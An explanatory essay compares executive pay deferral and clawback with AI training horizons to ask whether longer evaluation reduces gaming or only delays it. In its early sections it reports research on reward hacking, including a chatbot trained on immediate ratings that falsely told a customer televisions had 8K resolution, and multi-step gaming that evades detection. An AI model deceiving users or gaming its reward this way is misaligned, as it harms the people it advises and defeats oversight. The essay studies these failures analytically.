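# Does judging AI over a longer period reduce gaming or only postpone it?

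## What an evaluation horizon is and what counts as gaming it

An evaluation horizon is, roughly, the length of time over which work is judged. A company can pay its executives based on one year's profit or on several years' profit. A developer training an AI system can score a piece of advice as soon as the user has read it, or wait to see how well it worked. People often propose longer horizons to stop both humans and machines from chasing a short-term number at the expense of the goal it is meant to serve. It is unclear whether a longer horizon stops that behavior or only delays the damage until it is harder to trace.

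A finance chief who sees late in the year that profit will miss its target can raise that year's profit by canceling a research project, because research spending generally counts as a cost in the year the company spends it. The company may lose products the project would have led to, but that loss appears only some years later. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) presented a similar scenario to financial executives in a survey with 401 respondents. About 80% agreed that their company might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance. The scenario was hypothetical, so the figure measures willingness to make such cuts, not how often companies make them.

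The other case is a shopping assistant. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers played by another language model. In one example, the customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three sets on offer has it. A chatbot trained on ratings given right after each conversation told the customer that two of them did. A customer who believes this leaves the chat satisfied and gives a good rating, then discovers at home that the television isn't 8K.

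### Proxy and gaming

The year's profit and the customer's rating are both proxies, measured quantities that stand in for what the evaluator wants, here the long-run value of the company and the customer's benefit from the advice. Liang and colleagues quantify both the customer's rating, from 1 to 5, and the customer's true utility. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy something that lacks the feature they needed. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays 1,000 dollars when an 800-dollar set would have done scores 0.8. The deceived television buyer can give a rating of 5 even though their true utility is −1.

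Gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what it stands for. AI researchers usually call this reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes it as getting a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. The last condition matters because the designer may never find out.

Gaming, as defined here, requires neither bad intent nor rule-breaking. Graham and colleagues asked only about choices that accounting rules permit, and most of the executives they surveyed felt that giving up some value to hit a target was the right decision, given how harshly investors punish a miss. A research cut is also not always gaming, since canceling a poor project serves the company. Both kinds of cut can look the same in the accounts, which makes gaming in companies hard to measure from outside.

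*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. It proves that, over the full range of possible behaviors, this condition holds only in trivial cases, such as a reward that never varies or a proxy that ranks every behavior exactly as the true reward does. A score taken after five years is still a proxy, so waiting gives no general way around this result.

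*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy can be hacked does not tell us whether the behavior that training actually produces is beneficial or harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a standard for judging that. Its baseline is ordinary behavior, such as typical human driving, for which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking has occurred when a system optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. This test works well for total reward but less well for single acts. For example, an executive could game the measure by cutting research, which costs the company $10 million, and still pass the test because their other decisions earn it $15 million more than usual.

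### How scores and pay shape behavior

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by reward. The program follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. "More reward" refers to the return, a sum that runs over the present step and later ones:

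$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}\, r_T$$

Here r is the reward at each step and T is the last step that counts. The developer chooses the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting means using γ to give later rewards less weight. A reward of 100 that arrives ten steps later adds about 35 to the return if γ is 0.9 and about 90 if γ is 0.99. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Farquhar and colleagues call such training myopic.

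Chatbots often get their rewards from human judgments. Evaluators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. If false claims about televisions bring better ratings, training makes false claims more likely, even if the chatbot intends nothing.

Liang and colleagues also use a discounted sum for the customer. It adds up what the customer experiences from the end of the conversation, over a period long enough for the consequences of the purchase to appear. This sum need not cover the same period as the one that training maximizes.

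Unlike chatbots, executives can read their contract in advance. Besides a salary, they usually get variable pay, which can include bonuses, shares and options. A bonus is a payment for meeting a measured target, often the year's profit. A share grant gives the executive part of the company. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it is worthless at expiry unless the share price is above that level. Shares and options normally have a vesting date, when they become the executive's own, and an executive who leaves before then often loses them. Vesting dates are one form of deferral, which means paying a reward some time after the work.

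Companies can also reduce or recover pay after awarding it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* (2025), guidance from the British bank supervisor, distinguishes malus, which reduces deferred pay before it vests, from clawback, which makes the employee return pay that has already vested or been paid.

For example, under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* rules, a bank that awards a senior manager a £1 million bonus must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, which comes to £468,000. The deferred amount must vest over at least four years, no faster than in equal annual portions, which would be £117,000 a year over four years. At least half of the bonus must be in shares or similar instruments. The whole bonus stays open to clawback for at least seven years from the award, and the bank can extend this to ten if an investigation is under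 way.

### Four periods that "longer" can mean

Judging executives or AI systems "over a longer period" could mean any of four things. Suppose a company bases a bonus on profit in year one, pays it at the end of year three, and can reclaim it until the end of year five. Suppose also that a developer collects a rating at the end of each chat, uses it in a training run at the end of the month, and can correct it until the end of the quarter. Training credits each chat only with its own rating. Each row of the table lengthens one period and leaves the others unchanged.

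| Period | Longer for the executive | Longer for the shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization horizon: how far ahead later rewards count in choosing or crediting an action | The executive expects to stay ten years instead of three, and weighs many later bonuses | Training also credits a chat with the ratings of the customer's next ten chats |
| Observation window: the time between an act and the moment someone scores it | The bonus depends on profit in years one to three; payment still comes at the end of year three | The customer gives the rating two weeks later, with the television at home; the training run keeps its date |
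| Deferral: the delay before the reward arrives | Payment moves to the end of year four; the amount still depends on year one | The training run moves back a month and uses the same ratings |
| Clawback period: how long the evaluator can take a reward back | The company may reclaim the bonus until the end of year ten | The developer may correct a rating, and retrain on the correction, for a year |

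Deferring payment does not by itself give the evaluator new information about the work. A bonus based on year one's profit is the same size whether it is paid in year three or year four, and canceling the research project raises it by the same amount. Deferred shares are different because their value changes with the company's fortunes until they vest. A longer vesting period therefore lengthens both the deferral and the observation window, so a study comparing executives with long and short vesting periods will tend to measure both effects together.

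Regulators sometimes change one period without changing another. Under British rules described by the law firm CMS (2015), deferral for banks' senior managers ran for up to seven years and clawback for seven, extendable to ten. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral for these managers to four years but left the clawback periods unchanged.

The American rule separates the dates differently. According to the law firm Cooley (2022), listed companies must have a policy for recovering executives' pay when they have to correct their accounts. The policy covers the three completed fiscal years before the correction, whether or not the executive contributed to the error. Crowe's *Accounting restatement* adds that pay counts as received in the period when the company reached the target, even if it was paid later. Delaying a bonus by two years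 therefore does not keep it recoverable for two more years.

In AI training, Farquhar and colleagues deliberately separate the periods. Their method cuts the optimization horizon to a single step, so that training gives an action no credit for later rewards. To keep the system from being short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for how useful the action looks for the future. This is foresight approval, which the overseer gives without waiting to see the outcome. The remedy Liang and colleagues propose is hindsight feedback, a rating the evaluator gives after seeing a real or simulated outcome. Both methods bring the future into the reward, but only hindsight feedback lengthens the observation window, and it involves no real delay when the outcome is simulated.

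### Removed, delayed or changed in kind

Suppose a board lengthens one of these periods and then catches fewer cases of gaming. Executives may be gaming less. They may also be gaming as before, with the harm now arriving after the longer period ends. Or they may have switched to another form of gaming that the new arrangement does not penalize, which is called substitution. All three reduce the number of cases caught, so we cannot tell from that number which has happened. A single reform could also cause some of each.

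The most important measure is total gaming, which is the harm from every act of gaming, regardless of when it surfaces or whether anyone traces it. A longer evaluation period reduces gaming if it lowers this total, and only postpones gaming if the total stays about the same. This total is much easier to measure in experiments than in companies. Liang and colleagues wrote the product tables themselves, so they know which claims are false and what each customer lost. Nobody has such a table for a company, and a canceled project leaves no record of the products it would have yielded. Researchers therefore have to infer gaming from indirect signs, such as research spending that dips when profit is close to a target.

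The total harm from gaming can also stay the same while the type of gaming changes. In companies, the main distinction is between accruals management, which shifts reported profit between periods through accounting estimates without changing the business, and real earnings management, which raises profit by changing the business itself, as the research cut does. Suppose accounting maneuvers cost a company's owners 60 million dollars and research cuts cost them 40 million, and after a reform the figures are 10 million and 90 million. Someone who studied only the accounts would conclude that the reform was a great success, even though the total cost was still 100 million dollars. For AI systems, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step gaming, in which one undesired action earns the reward, from multi-step gaming, which needs at least two actions that are jointly necessary but not enough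 individually. They argue that multi-step gaming can be much harder to detect, so an evaluator who sees fewer bad single answers would still want to know whether the system is gaming the reward through sequences of actions.

To tell whether gaming has been removed or only delayed, someone has to keep checking after the evaluation window closes. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered this when it chose its four-year minimum deferral. It found that about 70% of the adverse outcomes of risk-taking in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, and less than half within three. Roughly 30% therefore surface after the minimum deferral ends, and the regulator relies partly on clawback to deal with them. The true share is probably higher, since the analysis excludes outcomes that nobody has discovered yet.

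Harm that surfaces may still be impossible to trace to the act that caused it. The television buyer can read the specification on the box and knows which conversation led to the purchase. A company with a thin product line in year six could blame the canceled project, a stronger competitor, bad luck, or the decisions of whoever ran the company in between. If a longer horizon shifts gaming toward harms that are hard to trace, the evaluator will find it harder to correct, even if there is no more of it overall. Waiting two more weeks before scoring would be enough to expose the false claim about the television, but a board would learn almost nothing about the research project in that time.

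## When waiting deters gaming and when it moves it: a worked model

The false claim about the television has a much higher surfacing rate than the canceled research project, where the surfacing rate is the chance per unit of time that the harm from an act becomes visible. It also has a much higher attribution probability, which is the chance that someone traces a visible harm to the act that caused it. A model with invented numbers shows how these two quantities determine whether a longer observation window stops gaming or moves it.

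### A single tactic

Suppose a tactic raises the proxy enough to earn the agent g in extra pay. Its harm surfaces at a constant rate of L per year, so the chance that it is still hidden after T years is e^(−LT). If the harm surfaces within the window, an investigator traces it to the agent with probability q, and the agent then pays a penalty P. The expected penalty is

$$P\,q\,\left(1-e^{-LT}\right)$$

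and the tactic pays as long as g is larger than this. A longer window raises the expected penalty, quickly at first and then more slowly, toward a ceiling of Pq. If g is above that ceiling, no window is long enough. If g is below it, the tactic stops paying once the window reaches

$$T^{*}=\frac{1}{L}\,\ln\frac{Pq}{Pq-g}$$

If the harm surfaces ten times more slowly, the evaluator has to wait ten times as long, but waiting still works. If investigators rarely trace the harm, though, the ceiling is low no matter how long the evaluator waits.

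### Adding a second tactic

Now give the agent a choice. The penalty P is 10 for either tactic, and the agent can use one of them or neither.

Tactic A, such as an accounting maneuver that auditors tend to find, earns the agent 6 and does harm of 5. The harm surfaces at a rate of 1 a year, and investigators trace it 90% of the time. Tactic B, which is closer to the canceled research project, earns only 3 and does harm of 12. Its harm surfaces at a rate of 0.1 a year, and investigators trace it 20% of the time. The table shows the agent's net gain from each tactic, which tactic it picks, and how many cases investigators would trace within the window if 100 agents faced the same choice.

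| Window | Net gain from A | Net gain from B | Agent uses | Harm per agent | Cases traced per 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 | 2.95 | A | 5 | 20 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 2.9 | B | 12 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 2.8 | B | 12 | 2 |
| 5 years | −2.9 | 2.2 | B | 12 | 8 |
| No limit | −3 | 1 | B | 12 | 20 |

The agent switches from A to B when the window reaches about 0.42 years, or five months. A still has a positive expected net gain at that point, and keeps it until the window reaches ln 3, or about 1.1 years. B has a positive expected net gain at every window length, because its gain is 3 and its expected penalty can never exceed Pq = 2.

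Lengthening the window from three months to a year thus raises the harm from 5 to 12, while traced cases fall from 20 in 100 to 2 in 100. An evaluator who counted traced cases would think the longer window had nearly ended the gaming. With these numbers and no way to improve tracing, the evaluator would do better to keep the window under five months and tolerate A.

If B is not available, the agent keeps using A until the window reaches 1.1 years and then stops gaming, so harm falls from 5 to 0. Whether a longer window works against A therefore depends on the agent's other options, which the evaluator cannot learn by studying A.

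The evaluator can also deter B by improving attribution or raising the penalty. With a five-year window, B's harm surfaces in time in 39% of cases, so the attribution probability would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.76. If it stayed at 0.2, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 38, which may be more than the agent has. If investigators traced B's harm 90% of the time, a window of a little over four years would deter B even if the harm surfaced just as slowly. The main obstacle to deterring B with a longer window is therefore poor tracing.

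In this model, the longer window increases harm only because B is more harmful than A and the agent can use only one tactic at a time. If B's harm were 2, the longer window would cut the total from 5 to 2, even though the agent would still be gaming. If the agent could use both tactics at once, it would do so under a short window, for a total harm of 17, and a window longer than 1.1 years would remove A and leave 12. The restriction to one tactic seems plausible for an executive who needs just enough extra profit to reach a target. Data would be needed to establish whether executives do switch tactics when companies adopt clawbacks.

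*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* points out that sanctions deter some people from causing harm and also influence which harmful act the others choose. Economists who study law enforcement call the second effect marginal deterrence. Sanctions that rise more steeply with harm push people who aren't deterred toward less harmful acts. The paper assumes that the authorities are equally likely to catch every kind of act, but of the two tactics above, B is both more harmful and harder to catch. Making the penalty proportional to harm would leave it at 10 for A and raise it to 24 for B, but B would still be worth using until the window reached nearly ten years.

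### Impatient agents and uneven surfacing

A penalty that may arrive in eight years worries most people less than one that may arrive next month. Suppose the agent discounts the future at a rate of r a year, so that a penalty at time t counts for only e^(−rt) of its size. Adding up the discounted penalty over every moment at which the harm could surface gives

$$\int_0^T P\,q\,L\,e^{-Lt}\,e^{-rt}\,dt \;=\; P\,q\,\frac{L}{L+r}\left(1-e^{-(L+r)T}\right)$$

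The new factor L/(L+r) is close to one when harm surfaces quickly and small when it surfaces slowly. At r = 0.1, A's ceiling falls from 9 to about 8.2, and A stops being worthwhile at 1.2 years instead of 1.1. B's ceiling halves, from 2 to 1, and deterring B with a five-year window now requires an attribution probability of 0.95. At r = 0.2, a five-year window fails to deter B even if attribution is certain, and the evaluator would have to wait about 7.7 years. Impatience therefore weakens a long window most against slow harms, which are the reason for having one. A chance that an executive will leave the company and escape any penalty has the same effect as a higher r, so the end of an executive's tenure is a separate problem.

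The constant surfacing rate is a simplification, and there is some evidence against it. At a constant rate, the 70% of adverse outcomes that the Prudential Regulation Authority saw surface within four years would imply about 59% within three, but the actual share was less than half. Bad decisions at banks seem to surface slowly at first and then faster, so more of them surface in the fourth year than the formula suggests, and fewer in the first two. This changes how long the evaluator should wait, but not the limit that poor tracing puts on the penalty.

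### How long an employer should wait

In the model so far, the evaluator loses nothing by waiting longer. Deferring an employee's bonus does cost the employer money, because an impatient employee values the bonus less the later it comes, and the employer has to pay more to make up the difference. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) weigh that cost against the information the employer gains by waiting.

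In the 2019 version of the paper, an agent makes one hidden choice at the start, either working carefully or saving effort by being careless. Evidence about the choice then trickles in. The employer judges each possible record of events by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that record is under the two choices:

$$1-\frac{\text{probability of the record if careless}}{\text{probability of the record if careful}}$$

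The measure is 0 for a record that careful and careless agents are equally likely to produce, and it approaches 1 for a record that a careless agent would almost never produce. Suppose a loan book fails at a rate of 1 a year under a careful manager and 2 a year under a careless one. The chance of surviving the first year is then 37% under the careful manager and 14% under the careless one. One year of survival scores 0.63, and two years score 0.86.

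The best score available at a given date can only rise as time passes, because the employer can always ignore the extra evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues call this best score "informativeness". In the loan example it equals 1 − e^(−LT), where L is now the difference between the two failure rates. The expected penalty above followed the same curve.

The best payout date follows in three steps.

1. If neither side minds risk and the employer cannot fine the agent, the employer should pay a bonus only after the record with the highest score, here survival up to the payout date. Any other record is weaker evidence of care, so paying for it buys less incentive per dollar.
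2. A bonus worth B to a careful agent is worth less to a careless one, who is less likely to collect it. The gap is B times informativeness. It has to cover the cost of the effort that a careless agent saves, so B must equal that cost divided by informativeness. Better evidence allows a smaller bonus.
3. The agent discounts the future faster than the employer does, by Δr a year. A bonus worth B to the agent therefore costs the employer B times e^(ΔrT).

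The employer picks the date that makes the product of these two effects as small as possible. Writing I(T) for informativeness, the best date is where

$$\frac{I'(T)}{I(T)}=\Delta r$$

The employer waits as long as informativeness grows by a larger percentage each year than the cost of delay, and pays when the two growth rates are equal. For the loan book, the solution is T = (1/L) ln(1 + L/Δr), which is 2.4 years when L = 1 and Δr = 0.1. If the effort saved is worth 1, the bonus then costs the employer 1.40. Paying after one year would cost 1.75 because the evidence is still thin, and paying after five years would cost 1.66 because the agent has had to wait longer while the evidence has hardly improved. If evidence arrives ten times more slowly, the best time to pay is after 6.9 years and the cost rises to 4, so the employer may decide that careful work is not worth inducing.

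This reasoning applies when the agent would accept the job for less than the bonus is worth. But if the agent has good offers elsewhere, the total value of the package must match them. A larger package gives the agent more to lose, so weaker evidence is enough and the employer can pay earlier. In the loan example, if the package must be worth 2, the employer needs informativeness of only 0.5, which the evidence reaches after about eight months. When information comes in bursts, as when a patent office rules on an application, the best contract may combine an early payment, mainly to match the outside offers, with a late one that uses the later evidence.

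Another example in the paper comes close to gaming. A short-term choice has an even chance of success each year, while a long-term choice starts with a lower chance, one in three in the paper's numbers, and improves. A first-year failure is therefore evidence in the agent's favor and scores 0.25. Failure followed by success scores about 0.33, and a first-year success scores −0.5. The best contract here would never reward a first-year success. An employer should hesitate before using it, since most agents could arrange a failure if they were paid to. The model excludes this possibility because its agent cannot tamper with the evidence.

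### When a regulator forces the employer to wait longer

If waiting improves the evidence, a regulator might require more of it. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) study what happens when a rule delays pay longer than the employer would choose. The employer is a bank's shareholders, and the agent is a manager who can make the bank less likely to fail by putting effort into managing risk. Shareholders expect the government to cover part of the losses from a failure, so even without being fooled by the manager, they want less of this effort than society does. In a 2021 summary of the argument, Hoffmann and colleagues call badly designed pay a symptom of this distortion. As the first remedy, they recommend higher capital requirements, which make shareholders bear more of the losses.

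If the rest of the contract stays fixed, a later payout date has two opposite effects on the manager's incentive to be careful. It strengthens the incentive by making the bonus depend on a longer period of survival, and weakens it by making the bonus worth less to an impatient manager. But shareholders can change the size of the bonus or the salary, so they can still induce any level of effort. The rule changes how much each level costs them, and Hoffmann and colleagues treat the added cost as a tax. Shareholders ask for more effort only if the tax is higher on low effort than on high effort.

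Where the tax falls depends on the timing and size of the bonus. Suppose shareholders would pay after one year to induce one level of effort and after three years to induce a higher level. A three-year minimum makes the lower level more expensive to induce but doesn't change the cost of the higher one, so the timing effect pushes shareholders toward higher effort. The size effect always pushes them toward lower effort, because higher effort generally takes a bigger bonus, and a bigger bonus costs more to delay.

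If the minimum deferral is only slightly longer than shareholders would have chosen, only the timing force operates. The minimum then raises effort if shareholders who wanted more effort would, without the rule, have delayed pay further. This is always true when the manager has good outside offers, because the market then fixes the value of the package and shareholders can get more effort only by tying it to a longer record. When outside offers are poor, shareholders can offer a bigger bonus instead, and the minimum's effect on effort depends on how evidence arrives. For one family of failure patterns in the paper, a slightly longer deferral raises effort if survival becomes more informative about the manager's care over time, and lowers it if survival is most informative in the early years.

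The constant failure rate lies exactly between these cases and makes it easy to calculate how a longer wait backfires. The cost of inducing a given level of effort is proportional to e^(ΔrT)/T, which is lowest at T = 1/Δr. If Δr is 0.25, shareholders who are free to choose the date pay after four years. A rule that moves the date to four years and five months adds about half a percent to the cost, and effort barely changes. Waiting six years adds 10%, eight years 36%, and twelve years nearly 150%. These percentages are the same for every level of effort, so the increase in money is greatest at the highest levels, where the bonus is largest. Each additional unit of effort therefore costs more, and shareholders choose to induce less effort.

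For every failure pattern and every outside offer, the effort that shareholders choose to induce falls to zero as the minimum deferral grows without limit. This is because a manager who is asked for no effort needs no bonus, and a contract with no bonus incurs no tax. The proof requires that shareholders be free to decide how much care to pay for, but it doesn't require the bank to make a loss or close. A regulator who could observe care and demand it would not face the problem.

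The paper models a clawback rule as the loss of unpaid bonus if the bank fails before a set date. Such a rule changes nothing when shareholders would impose the same condition themselves. If they are forced to hold a bonus until year four instead of year three, they would already make it depend on the bank's survival through year four, because they can use the extra year's evidence at no extra cost. If the manager has good outside offers and the deferral is long, shareholders also turn part of the bonus into salary, which the rule does not cover. Extending clawback to salaries would prevent this and can make long deferral effective again. The regulator would still have to know how quickly evidence arrives for each kind of employee, because a rule that suits a trader may backfire for a chief executive.

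The theory also gives a reason to be careful when comparing companies, because an early payout date doesn't necessarily mean that an employer wants short-term behavior. If the failure rate is constant and outside offers are poor, the cheapest payout date is 1/Δr however much effort the employer wants. Under some other failure patterns, employers who want more care pay sooner.

### Why substitution does not appear in this theory

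When deferral backfires in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, the manager takes less care because shareholders have stopped paying for more care. The manager does not switch to another form of gaming, because several of the paper's assumptions rule that out.

The most visible assumption is that more effort lowers the bank's failure rate at every date. This rules out an act that makes the bank safer for three years and more dangerous afterward, which is what a manager facing a three-year window would look for. A second assumption matters as much, though it gets less attention in the paper. The contract depends on whether the bank fails, which everyone can see and which is also the harm the regulator cares about. Anything the manager does to improve the record therefore reduces the harm as well. Tactic B can't occur in this setting, because it improves the record, compared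 with A, while making the harm worse.

Hoffmann and colleagues consider a manager who chooses both how much effort to put in and how much risk to take. They argue that timing and bonus size still determine which combinations a deferral rule makes more expensive. That seems right for combinations that shareholders can tell apart by waiting, but it does not cover a choice whose consequences never enter the record.

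An earlier model, in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015), comes closer to a choice between tactics. A bank employee brings in business and checks its quality. The bank sees the new business at once but learns its quality only over time, as loans default or customers cancel. Without regulation, the bank may pay an immediate bonus for new business and a later one for quality. A rule that delays all bonuses leads the bank to tie the new-business bonus to later performance too, and the employee checks quality more carefully. But if the bank was not paying an immediate bonus, because the later one already gave the employee enough reason to find customers, the rule can make the employee less careful.

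These two tasks do not compete, however. Doing more of one makes extra effort on the other neither harder nor easier, and an employee who expects a larger reward for diligence has more reason to find customers. According to the paper, the analysis could allow for some conflict between the tasks, and if the conflict were severe, the bank would give them to different people. A company cannot easily split the job of a finance chief, who controls both the accounts and the research budget and can use either to meet a profit target.

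In *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality*, the manager can both work productively and manipulate reported earnings, while an auditor and an enforcement agency monitor the reports. Ewert and Wagenhofer find that stronger enforcement can lower both the company's value and the quality of its reports, typically once enforcement becomes too strong, and that this can happen even if enforcement is free.

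The likelihood ratio shows how adding tactic B would affect *Only Time Will Tell*. An honest agent never has harm traced to them, so their record is always clean. Over five years, an agent using A keeps a clean record about 11% of the time, and an agent using B about 92% of the time. Five clean years therefore score 0.89 as evidence against A and 0.08 as evidence against B. Each score equals the expected penalty for that tactic in the two-tactic model, divided by P. The score against B never rises above 0.2, however long the employer waits.

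## Evidence from executives whose pay vests later

In the two-tactic model, the agent gained from tactic B at every window length because investigators rarely traced the harm to the agent. Pay in shares partly avoids that problem. An executive who still holds shares when the harm lowers the share price loses money, even if nobody works out why the price fell. Longer vesting might therefore deter executives from cutting research, if the damage lowers the price before they can sell. This is hard to test because boards choose vesting periods to suit their companies, and a company that chooses long vesting may be patient in other ways too. The most convincing studies use cases where something close to chance changed the executive's horizon.

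### Pay duration and accounting maneuvers

Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2012), in *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation*, introduced a measure called pay duration. It averages the vesting periods of the parts of a year's pay, giving each part a weight equal to its share of the total:

$$D=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,t_i}{\text{salary}+\text{bonus}+\sum_i v_i}$$

Here v is the value of each grant of shares or options and t is its vesting period in years. Salary and bonus have a vesting period of zero. A grant that vests in equal annual portions over t years counts as (t + 1)/2 years, the average wait for a portion.

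Suppose a CEO receives a salary of $1 million, a bonus of $0.5 million, shares worth $1.5 million that vest after three years, and options worth $1 million that vest in four equal annual portions. The average wait for the options is 2.5 years. Pay duration is the average wait across all pay, weighted by value, with salary and bonus counted as zero. Here it is (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 2.5)/4, or 1.75 years. In American data for 2006 to 2009, Gopalan and colleagues found an average of about 1.22 years for all executives and 1.44 years for CEOs. Most grants took three to five years to vest in full, but salary, bonuses and portions that vest early lower the average.

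Companies whose CEOs had shorter pay duration also had higher abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments to profit beyond what a company's size, growth and assets would predict. The link appeared only for adjustments that raise profit. It was stronger in small companies, young companies and companies with thinly traded shares, where managers can probably mislead investors more easily. CEOs with shorter pay duration were also more likely to avoid reporting a loss by managing both their accounts and their operations. We would not expect this if long vesting merely pushed executives from one kind of gaming to the other.

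However, these comparisons are between companies that chose different pay. In the published version, *Duration of Executive Compensation* (2014), pay duration is longer in companies with more growth opportunities, more research, lower risk and better recent share returns. A low-risk company may have less need to smooth its profits, however it pays its CEO. To address this, Gopalan and colleagues predicted each CEO's pay duration from the typical duration among CEOs in the same city and movements in the whole stock market, and the link with accruals became stronger. That method assumes that neighboring CEOs' pay has no other connection to a company's accounting, which could be wrong if nearby companies share business customs or auditors.

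Gopalan and colleagues also offer a reason boards do not make all pay long-term. In their theoretical model, a risk-averse CEO who receives only long-term pay chooses long projects but avoids risks that shareholders want the company to take.

### Investment cuts in the quarter when shares vest

In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) looked at when shares and options vest. The amount that vests in a given quarter depends mostly on grants the board made several years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect the company's current opportunities. They used 26,724 quarterly observations from 2006 to 2010 and compared each company with itself in other quarters.

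When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, CEOs sold about $140,000 more of their shares that quarter, and growth in research and capital spending fell. At a company of median size, the fall was about $1.8 million a year. Analysts raised their profit forecasts in the same quarter. Companies were more likely to issue optimistic guidance and to report profits that narrowly beat the forecasts.

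Boards are unlikely to have produced this result by scheduling vesting for periods when they expected few good investments. They would have had to predict such dips to the quarter, years ahead, and the result holds even for grants that are at least two years old. It is harder to rule out that CEOs normally spend too much and that vesting makes them cut waste. Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in operating costs or sales growth, which counts against a general drive for efficiency. But they could observe how much companies invested, not whether the abandoned projects were any good.

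The estimated cuts are modest, which may be because CEOs also have holdings that vest later. CEOs in the sample had an average of $5.7 million in unvested shares and options. In quarters when anything vested, the amount was about $2.1 million. If a CEO sells all of it after a cut that temporarily raises the price by 1%, the gain is about $21,000. If the price later falls 1% below where it would have been without the cut, the unvested holdings lose about $57,000. The CEO comes out ahead only if the temporary rise is more than about 2.7 times as large as the later fall. This rough calculation ignores shares the CEO owns outright and assumes that the fall comes before the remaining holdings vest.

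Edmans and colleagues measured how investment changes around vesting dates, not how it changes when every grant takes longer to vest. A CEO whose shares vest after five years instead of three still reaches a vesting date, and may cut investment then. To learn whether the length of the vesting period matters, we need cases in which that length changed.

### The companies that dropped their vesting periods

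One such case came from an American accounting standard, FAS 123-R, adopted in 2004. It required companies to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. A company could avoid the expense on old options by letting them vest before the standard took effect. In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020), Ladika and Sautner studied 723 companies that did this. Their CEOs' incentives from unvested shares and options fell by 78%, the largest drop at these companies in ten years.

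Comparing these companies directly with others would be misleading, because fast-growing companies tend to grant more options and also to invest more. Ladika and Sautner instead used the date on which each company had to comply. The standard applied from the first fiscal year that began after June 15, 2005, so a company whose year ended in June had to comply from July 2005, but one whose year ended in May could wait until June 2006. Most companies had fixed their fiscal years long before, for reasons unrelated to options. Companies with the earlier deadline were much more likely to speed up vesting in 2005, and those with the later deadline in 2006, so Ladika and Sautner could check whether investment also fell in different years.

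When companies sped up vesting, their CEOs cut both capital spending and research, and total investment fell by $14 million at the median company. The cuts were larger where the CEO's horizon had shortened more. These companies soon reported higher profits and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a time. Over the next year, their CEOs exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

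The main reason to think faster vesting caused the cuts is that the accounting deadline had no obvious effect on investment except through vesting. In an earlier draft, Ladika and Sautner (2014) found no such investment gap between the groups in the years before the standard. The cuts also occurred only in industries with weak competition and mainly at companies that few analysts followed, where a CEO could more easily make them without consequences. Companies that sped up vesting went on to trail the stock market by about 14% over two years, after adjusting for risk. That suggests some of the lost investment was worthwhile, though companies that choose to drop vesting periods may have other weaknesses.

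The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The draft estimated a $3 million fall in capital spending relative to the industry average, and its estimated fall in research spending was not statistically significant. The method also covers only companies that would consider speeding up vesting.

In the draft, Ladika and Sautner also found that the shorter horizon had no effect on discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgment. They suggest that executives avoided accounting maneuvers because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on corporate reporting, had recently made them riskier. Executives responded to the shorter horizon by changing investment, so a board that checked the accounts for unusual adjustments would have missed the response.

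Vesting periods also affect how long executives stay. In a later summary of their work, Ladika and Sautner report that more CEOs left voluntarily after companies sped up vesting, and that those who left were typically in their mid-fifties. A CEO who is about to leave has less reason to care about the company's later performance, so these departures may explain some of the change in conduct.

All of this evidence comes from companies that shortened vesting periods. Lengthening them may not have an equal and opposite effect, because executives can ask for more cash or a bigger grant in return.

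### Narrow votes for long-term pay

In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, Flammer and Bansal (2017) studied 808 proposals, voted on at shareholder meetings from 1997 to 2012, that asked American companies to give executives more long-term pay. One such proposal passed at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications equipment company, in 2005 with 50.1% of the vote. A company where a similar proposal won 49.9% should be much like Lucent, so comparing companies just above and just below 50%, a method called regression discontinuity design, comes close to assigning long-term pay at random.

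Share returns on the day of the vote were about 1.14 percentage points higher at companies where a proposal narrowly passed than at companies where one narrowly failed. Research spending rose by roughly 0.4% to 0.5% of assets, compared with a sample average of 3.9%. The companies also produced more patents, and later patents cited them more often. Profitability dipped in the year of the vote, by too little to distinguish from chance, and then rose, with return on assets 0.9 percentage points higher in years two to four.

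We would expect this pattern if executives had been turning down worthwhile long projects. It also bears on the main gap in the vesting evidence, because companies spent more on research and later earned more. But Flammer and Bansal caution that their method can't show whether the research caused the higher profits.

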